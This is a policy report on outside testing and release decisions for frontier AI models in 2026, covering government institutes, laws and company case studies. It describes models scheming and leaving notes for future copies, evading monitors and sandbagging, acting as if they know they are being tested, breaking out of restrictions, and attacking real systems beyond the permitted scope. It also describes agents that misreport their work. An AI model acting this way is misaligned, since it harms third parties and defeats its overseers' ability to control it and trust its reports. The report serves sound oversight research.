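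Neither percentage measures how often the released product will attack someone, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI also named simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, as the main limitation of its results. Astra might have behaved better in response to signs that it was being tested, or worse in response to signs that nobody could get hurt. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

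AISI used past incidents to help assess the model, and it believes it can scale up these methods considerably. It said that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

### A test that lasted less time than planned

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the simulated company network it had built with SpecterOps. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

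| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected to use this cyber test for months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, which must have been one of the model's faster runs. To compare successive models, a government institute now has to build a harder test, and it may get little use out of that one too.

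The network was harder to break into than earlier test ranges but easier than a well-guarded company's. It had automated protection on individual machines, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The NCSC warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

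Other conditions may have led AISI to underestimate the models. Better supporting software, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. AISI published its findings two weeks after the model went on sale. British ministers heard about the findings before publication, and the Prime Minister saw the results. Organisations that needed to strengthen their own defences did not get the findings until after the model was available.

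### An accident at the UK institute

In 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

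OpenAI explained that AISI had disabled the model's cyber filters and connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but the agents went beyond the permitted networks.

AISI published a report on the incident, an account of its security changes in October and an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour later that month. That is a good example of openness, but the accident weakens any assumption that a government laboratory is automatically a safer place for a model with reduced safeguards.

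### The American executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects government systems. The order gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

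Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part. The law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that an earlier proposal allowed 90 days. The White House had postponed a planned signing over concerns that the original order could make American companies less competitive. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, not at public release, so officials would see it before customers in a limited preview do.

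The order does not authorize the government to require a licence or approval before release. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order sets up processes such as classified tests and a review period. If Congress later made reviews compulsory, the agencies would already have much of what they need to carry them out.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but still had not published it more than a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and hostile states could learn what worries the government. Those risks are a much weaker reason to withhold the terms on which companies take part.

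The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Another assessor would add time and cost, but this seems a sensible way to get a second opinion on work that most private evaluators are not allowed to see.

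### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

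The companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised that by December 31 each would have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By the same day, they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

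None of these milestones requires the auditor to test a model before release or specifies what the auditor must be allowed to see. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only checks whether staff followed the company's own procedures. Such a check has some value, especially for monitoring inside the company, but it does not replace trying to make the model fail.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could profit from stricter rules on who qualifies as an auditor. Her question still needs an answer, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

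### What the EU and the states require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

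Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must normally test a model themselves and have independent outsiders evaluate it before putting it on the European market. The evaluations cover serious risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A company is exempt from outside evaluation if it can show that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. A company that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

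Companies must give evaluators enough access, information and time for the work. Depending on the test, that can include access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The American order's 30 calendar days is about as long, but it is the most a company is asked to give. The code also forbids companies to store or analyse evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which stops a developer from learning the test while it is under way.

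The exemptions are reasonable in principle, since repeating every test on a slightly changed model would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer is the first to judge whether a new model is similar enough to an old one, and a series of such comparisons could miss a gradual increase in risk, as Apollo's comparisons could. The phrase "enough access" will also mean little unless the Commission is prepared to challenge how a company interprets it.

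American states have required disclosure more than testing. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though a company could comply by reporting that it used none. Lawmakers removed a requirement for annual audits before the bill passed. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

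Disclosure is cheaper for companies than compulsory testing and still puts some pressure on them, since a customer or journalist can ask a company why a rival used outside evaluators and it did not. Disclosure works less well if readers can't tell a thorough evaluation from a brief one.

### The record of an earlier promise

In 2023 the Biden administration began collecting similar voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to have both insiders and outsiders test models before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept their commitments.

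OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did especially badly on their commitment to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven of them scoring zero.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would get a low score. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most other commitments. The study therefore shows that outsiders often could not confirm that companies had kept their promises, not that the companies broke half of them. This inability to confirm is still a serious weakness in an arrangement that relies on reputation for enforcement. The wide spread in scores also suggests that voluntary promises work best for companies that already want to be seen keeping them.

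### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that it already reaches every major American frontier developer. NIST says its agreements are flexible enough to respond to rapid changes in AI, whereas a law might require a test that models outgrow within months, as they did with Zero Energy. Companies may also share more with a partner than with a regulator, because a developer has less reason to hand over a reduced-safeguard model and its unfinished filters if an official could use the findings to block a launch. The administration argues in the executive order that burdensome regulation would hold back American innovation.

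Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced in November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a Republican. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before its first release or after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

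The deadline prevents a slow agency from holding up a product indefinitely, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it didn't finish testing in time. The NSA would need enough testers to handle several launches in the same month, and a legal duty on developers does not give it more staff.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that relies more on private evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and capable of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring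 more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A judge would protect companies from an administration that wanted to punish them for political reasons, which is a realistic concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the threshold is high, and the evidence from a pre-release test is often uncertain. If AISI's Astra results came before a court, the developer could fairly argue that the attacks were simulated and the filters were off. The government might struggle to show a near-term risk of a billion dollars' damage, even if its worry was justified. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it is proposing, so lawmakers have reason to examine that threshold closely.

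Other proposals differ over how to divide power between the federal government and the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's principles include a federal role in testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new requirements on third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

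The same article describes a gap in Representative Ted Lieu's bill, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured tests, and covers only systems offered to third parties. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it apparently would not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

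Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect them to use their new powers, though states may move faster. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) sees support for safety rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

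Of the rules a government could impose, requiring developers to give outside testers access has the strongest case. Voluntary agreements have produced useful tests, but a developer is most likely to refuse a test when it is behind schedule or expects a bad result, which is when outside testing matters most. A law requiring developers to give qualified testers a fixed minimum time with each model would address that problem without requiring the government to approve every model. It is harder to justify letting officials block a release while the tests are as uncertain as AISI's own caveats suggest, although waiting for better tests is also risky because a dangerous model could arrive first.

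## How test findings change a model or its release

A test finding changes a model or its release only if someone at the company acts on it, whether the finding came from a government institute, a nonprofit or one of the company's own engineers. Many things can go wrong between the first report and the release.

### From report to retest

Suppose a tester asks a coding agent to tidy one folder. The agent deletes a file elsewhere, then reports that it touched nothing outside the folder. The tester sends the company the transcript, the model version and the settings.

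An engineer tries to reproduce the fault, which is harder than with ordinary software because a model can respond differently each time. If the fault appears in 5% of the agent's runs, an engineer who repeats the task ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it. If busy, the engineer might then close the report as a fluke.

Staff then rate the fault's severity. They consider how much harm it could do, how often it happens, whether someone could trigger it on purpose and whether another safeguard would stop it. Companies have no common severity scale. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working with others in the industry to define one for jailbreaks.

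The severity rating affects how quickly staff deal with the fault, but someone must also decide which team will fix it. Security engineers could block the agent's access to other folders. The post-training team could train it to stay within its task and report honestly. Blocking access is quicker and protects the files, but leaves the agent just as likely to lie about what it did.

Some faults need an immediate response. In August 2026, OpenAI set up a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A month later, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release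 over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most urgent kind, OpenAI seems to have been slow to act on it.

After a fix, staff test the model again. By the 3/n rule, they need about 60 clean runs of the folder task to rule out the old failure rate of 5% with reasonable confidence, so 20 are not enough. They should also try different tasks, in case the model has only learned to leave that one file alone, and ordinary requests, in case it now refuses to delete anything.

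OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra couldn't pass those simply by remembering attacks from its training. OpenAI also ran these tests without its production safeguards, so a good filter couldn't make up for bad behavior by the model.

Someone then decides whether the remaining faults are tolerable. Waiting until every fault is gone would mean never releasing anything.

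### Responses in order of cost

The easiest response to a test finding is to change the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which takes minutes. OpenAI did this to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy while it restored the previous version. This approach works best when the model can already behave well and only needs prompting. But the model's weights don't change, so the unwanted behavior may return in a long conversation or in a product whose developer writes different instructions.

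A filter takes more computing power, partly because it has to run all the time. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Filters also block legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. In a million requests, it will block 99 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

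Filters suit abilities that are useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others, since the company may not want to remove the ability. They are a weaker remedy for a model that misbehaves without being asked to, because the model still tends to misbehave when the filter fails. OpenAI says it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitors.

New training data can correct a model's behaviour, especially when the model never saw examples of what it should do, but the model may instead learn just to pass the test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

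That is a large improvement, and it was measured by what the model did, not by reading its reasoning. However, six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer worried that Astra, which is unusually good at detecting evaluations, might be behaving well to pass them.

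OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. A drop in misbehaviour is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. Staff can partly compensate by checking the model's actions and their effects, but some kinds of deception leave little evidence outside the written reasoning.

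Retraining means returning to an earlier checkpoint or starting again with different data. It suits faults that affect the whole model, but it can take weeks or months, so a company may leave the most fundamental changes for its next model. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pre-training data, which the company could not have made just before launch.

Restricted access works if a feature is dangerous mainly because of who might use it, and if the company can tell those people apart from its legitimate customers. But a trusted customer's agent can still exceed its instructions, and thieves can still steal the weights.

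A delay reduces a model's risk only if staff use the time to make changes. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which gave engineers time to strengthen isolation and extend monitoring.

Cancellation protects the public from a product that the company can't fix in time, but the company loses the revenue and the work already done. The model may still pose risks inside the company. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that the company had not said whether it would keep testing the model internally, although most of its recent incidents had come from internal evaluations.

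With published weights, which the company can't recall, it has to get the response right the first time.

### GPT-4o's borrowed voice

During testing in 2024, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In one recording that OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red-teamer's. GPT-4o produces sound directly instead of writing text for a fixed synthetic voice to read, so it can in principle produce almost any voice. People could use a model that copies voices on demand to commit fraud.

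According to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI trained the model on ideal answers spoken in its approved voices. It also added a classifier that checks the model's speech as it is produced and ends the conversation if the voice is not the one the user selected. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the selected voice, and about 96% of its detections in English were correct.

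OpenAI acknowledged that the underlying model could still imitate people by accident. The filter hides this fault from users. This is a reasonable solution because the unwanted output is easy to recognise and OpenAI controls all access to the model, but it would be a poor one if OpenAI published the weights.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it to customers or inside the company. When Apollo gave the model a strong goal, it schemed and deceived people at very high rates. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

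Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. According to the model's system card, the checkpoint was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and staff found that they had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. They fixed the problem, ran tests that largely reproduced Apollo's scenarios, and reported that the released model deceived people about as often as other models did.

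Anthropic did not ask Apollo to formally assess a later version. Its explanation, that training data was missing, is plausible, and this is a much more definite cause than most faults have. But Apollo had given the strongest advice an evaluator can give, and Anthropic decided by itself that the advice no longer applied. A second assessment by Apollo would have settled the matter better, though it might have delayed the launch.

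Anthropic published the advice, which a company worried only about its reputation would have left out. Anthropic did not say whether it would have fixed the fault without Apollo, but it probably would have, since its own staff had found much the same behaviour.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked outsiders to review an experiment meant to test whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" ability in biology or hacking, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. METR (2025) read a draft of the method, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

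METR's main concern was ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA result could therefore determine whether it counted as High.

OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also created laboratory procedures with deliberate errors and added them to the training data for its simulated attack, so that the attack would train the skill the test measured. It published more about how often the model refused questions and what resources OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

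| Type of recommendation | METR's recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The total is eight, while OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The difference may come from an urgent request for clear criteria on when a model counts as High, which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a "holistic" decision. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them.

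Many of the suggestions OpenAI declined were for extra testing. It had told reviewers to suggest only things it could do within 14 business days with data it could obtain, so they may have left out some useful ideas. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR's work made the experiment more convincing, but there is no sign that it changed the decision to publish.

### Astra's restricted hacking features

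On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

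Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training. Staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed only that summer. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra combined several flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the browser's host computer.

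By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. It trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, made it stricter with accounts that looked risky, and extended its internal monitoring to outside users. It also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through its Daybreak programme.

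The main evidence that these measures were enough came from OpenAI, although outside red-teamers also attacked the safeguards. AISI tested the model without its hacking filters and found the unrequested supply chain attacks, which was less reassuring. Transformer mentioned these findings in its coverage of the launch, so OpenAI presumably knew of them when it released Astra and relied on its filters and monitors to guard against such attacks.

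OpenAI also had a financial interest both in releasing Astra and in publicising the finding. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Delaying Astra was expensive, which makes the finding more credible. But announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general use also advertises it to companies that want such a model for their own defence.

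### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI's staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. Mint reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI dropped the release.

In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. OpenAI wants an agent that keeps trying when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But a persistent agent may also try to get around a restriction meant to stop it. A company that rewards finishing the task, and measures obedience less carefully, is likely to see more of this behaviour.

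OpenAI did not publish the scores or say what scores the model would have needed to pass. About seven weeks later, it began selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The obvious check would be to give the newer model the tests its predecessor failed and publish both sets of results.

| Case | Who found it | Main finding | What changed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Probably outside: red-teamers | Accidental imitation of users' voices | Training on approved voices, and a filter | OpenAI |
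| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Outside: Apollo, with similar findings by Anthropic | Frequent scheming in an early checkpoint | More training before release | Anthropic |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Outside: METR | Gaps in a test of worst-case misuse | OpenAI corrected and extended the experiment | METR, from OpenAI's published paper |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Internal, with expert assessments | Critical hacking ability | Delay, stronger safeguards, restricted features | Mainly OpenAI; AISI tested the model without hacking filters |
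| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work | No public release | No outside check disclosed |

In these five cases, outsiders' findings changed the model or the experiment, while the company's own findings changed the release. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because staff have the model for longer and can take a result straight to the people who set the launch date. Outsiders usually reach those people through the staff whose work they are criticising.

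### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, to review the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or an appointee, decides and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. A model judged High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one judged Critical also needs them during development.

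OpenAI is bound by its own conclusion that a model has reached a threshold, which it draws from all the evidence together rather than from any single score. That evidence includes outside tests and expert opinions when the company asks for them. In 2025, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new framework an improvement but not much of a commitment, because it generally didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

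A company can reasonably reply that fixed scores go out of date. If OpenAI had used ExploitBench alone to decide Astra's status, it would have relied on a contaminated test. Judgement also led OpenAI to an expensive conclusion in that case. But when a launch is close, judgement is easier to bend than a fixed score, and outsiders who don't know the standard can't tell whether that happened. OpenAI could fix its thresholds before testing, give them to an outside reviewer and explain any later change, which is close to what METR suggested.

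The decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it seems to have been a choice by OpenAI's leaders rather than a requirement of the framework. Jain described faults in the model's obedience and honesty, and said it missed a "bar" without referring to a threshold in the framework. The leaders could have released the model anyway, and a future chief executive might do so in a similar case.

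OpenAI is changing its rules, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's life, so a bad result can stop internal use as well as a launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a full written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI still describes safety cases of this kind as an aspiration.

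Anthropic's October 2024 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. It committed the company to pausing if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The version that took effect in February 2026 relies more on regular Risk Reports, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasons that stopping alone might only leave the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but the same test result could then stop a release one year and not the next, depending on what a rival is doing.

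Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. Early warning tests are supposed to show when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, staff must argue in a safety case that they have made the risks manageable, and a governance body of Google employees decides whether to accept the case before outside release. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

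None of these frameworks gives an outside evaluator a veto. When METR compared three early company policies, it found only intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Embedded evaluators have since gained much better access, but the terms for Apollo's work at OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concern what Apollo may see and publish. Publishing findings can embarrass a company into delaying a release, but only if the evaluator publishes before the launch.

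Board directors are the closest thing to outsiders with real power over a release. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the company agreed that its board's safety committee could halt a release. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chaired the committee at the time. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and can elect a majority of the company's board. Both bodies depend heavily on what staff tell them, and a committee that hears about a serious finding a day before launch will find it hard not to approve the release.

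Governments have some power as well. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, though it would have to build a case first. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable while it remains in the framework. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Neither law lets an evaluator who finds something alarming shortly before a launch stop it.

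### Evidence of influence

Companies choose which findings to publish and prefer the ones they fixed, so a finding that staff dismissed or fixed badly is much less likely to appear in a system card. Even a complete list of successful fixes would not show how useful outside testing was, because the company might have found the same faults by itself.

Counting testers does little to show whether their findings changed a model or its release. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which collects companies' accounts of their safety practices, OpenAI illustrates its red-teaming by citing GPT-4o's 100-odd testers, their languages and their countries. These figures describe OpenAI's testing effort and would be the same if it had ignored everything the testers reported.

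METR's review of gpt-oss is better evidence because METR kept its own record, including the recommendations OpenAI declined. The review shows that METR changed the experiment, but not whether the original experiment would have led to the same conclusion. The share of METR's recommendations that OpenAI accepted also partly reflects OpenAI's rule against suggesting changes that would take a long time.

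The Astra decisions are more persuasive in one respect, since a company is unlikely to delay or cancel a product just to look responsible, but their cause is harder to establish. OpenAI paused training after a real break-in at Hugging Face as well as a worrying test result. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days after disclosing more misbehaviour by its agents, when the White House was about to host AI executives. The test results may have been enough on their own, or they may have mattered more because OpenAI was under public scrutiny.

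Better records would answer many of these questions. Before testing begins, a company could write down what it plans to release, when, and which results would change the plan. For each serious finding, it could then record who reported it and when, whether staff already knew about it, how severe they judged it to be, what they did, and who retested the model. If someone lowered a severity rating shortly before launch, the record should include the reason.

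To measure what outsiders add, the company could finalize its own list of faults before reading theirs. Suppose staff have found 40 faults and outsiders report 25, of which 15 are already on the staff list and 10 are new. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total. Staff had found 15 of the outsiders' 25 faults, or 60%, so their 40 may be about 60% of all the faults, for a total of about 67. The two groups together found 50, leaving perhaps 17 that nobody has found.

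Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The method assumes that the two groups search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, but neither is likely to be true. Both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so 17 would be closer to a minimum.

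A public list of unrepaired faults would help attackers, so companies have a good reason not to publish these records immediately. They could give an auditor the full records and publish only the totals at first, adding details of each fault once it is safe. The totals should include findings the company rejected and known faults that it left in the model at release.

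## What access and time outside testers get

A company decides what outside testers can see and for how long. Its statement that outsiders tested a model therefore means little unless the company also discloses the access and time it gave them.

### From the finished product to the company's files

A company can give outside testers access only once the product is released. Anyone with an account can then notice and report a fault, such as the coding agent deleting a file outside its folder and then denying it, but usage limits may stop testers from repeating the task often enough to measure how common the fault is. If the product refuses a request, testers can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability, was trained to refuse or is blocked by a filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of each kind of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier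 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They note that waiting for release places the least burden on the company's security and staff, but outsiders can't find a dangerous ability before the public has it.

Testers with API access to an unreleased model can find out how often it deletes the wrong file when acting as an agent, and which instructions make this more likely. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can cut the connection. The main risk is that someone steals an evaluator's access key, as attackers did with METR's key to public models. METR restricts most logins to approved devices and lets its researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use (METR, 2026).

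If testers get a model with reduced safeguards and can switch its filters on and off, they can measure its underlying ability and how much protection the filters add beyond the model's own refusals. But a dishonest tester could use such a model to carry out a real cyberattack.

Testers who can read the model's raw reasoning may be able to tell a lie from a mistake. If an agent wrote "better not to mention the other file" before reporting success, the omission was deliberate. The reasoning can also show that a model failed a test on purpose. But the company worries that a competitor could use the raw reasoning to train an imitation.

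Testers can learn more if they can also edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, in a comparison with a different starting rate, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is the kind of measurement cheema wanted from Anthropic.

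Fine-tuning lets testers check whether an ability that safety training seems to have removed is still there. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some large models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. This check matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model or the company plans to publish the weights. The testers' training examples and methods would be useful to an attacker, so the company has to trust the testers to store both safely.

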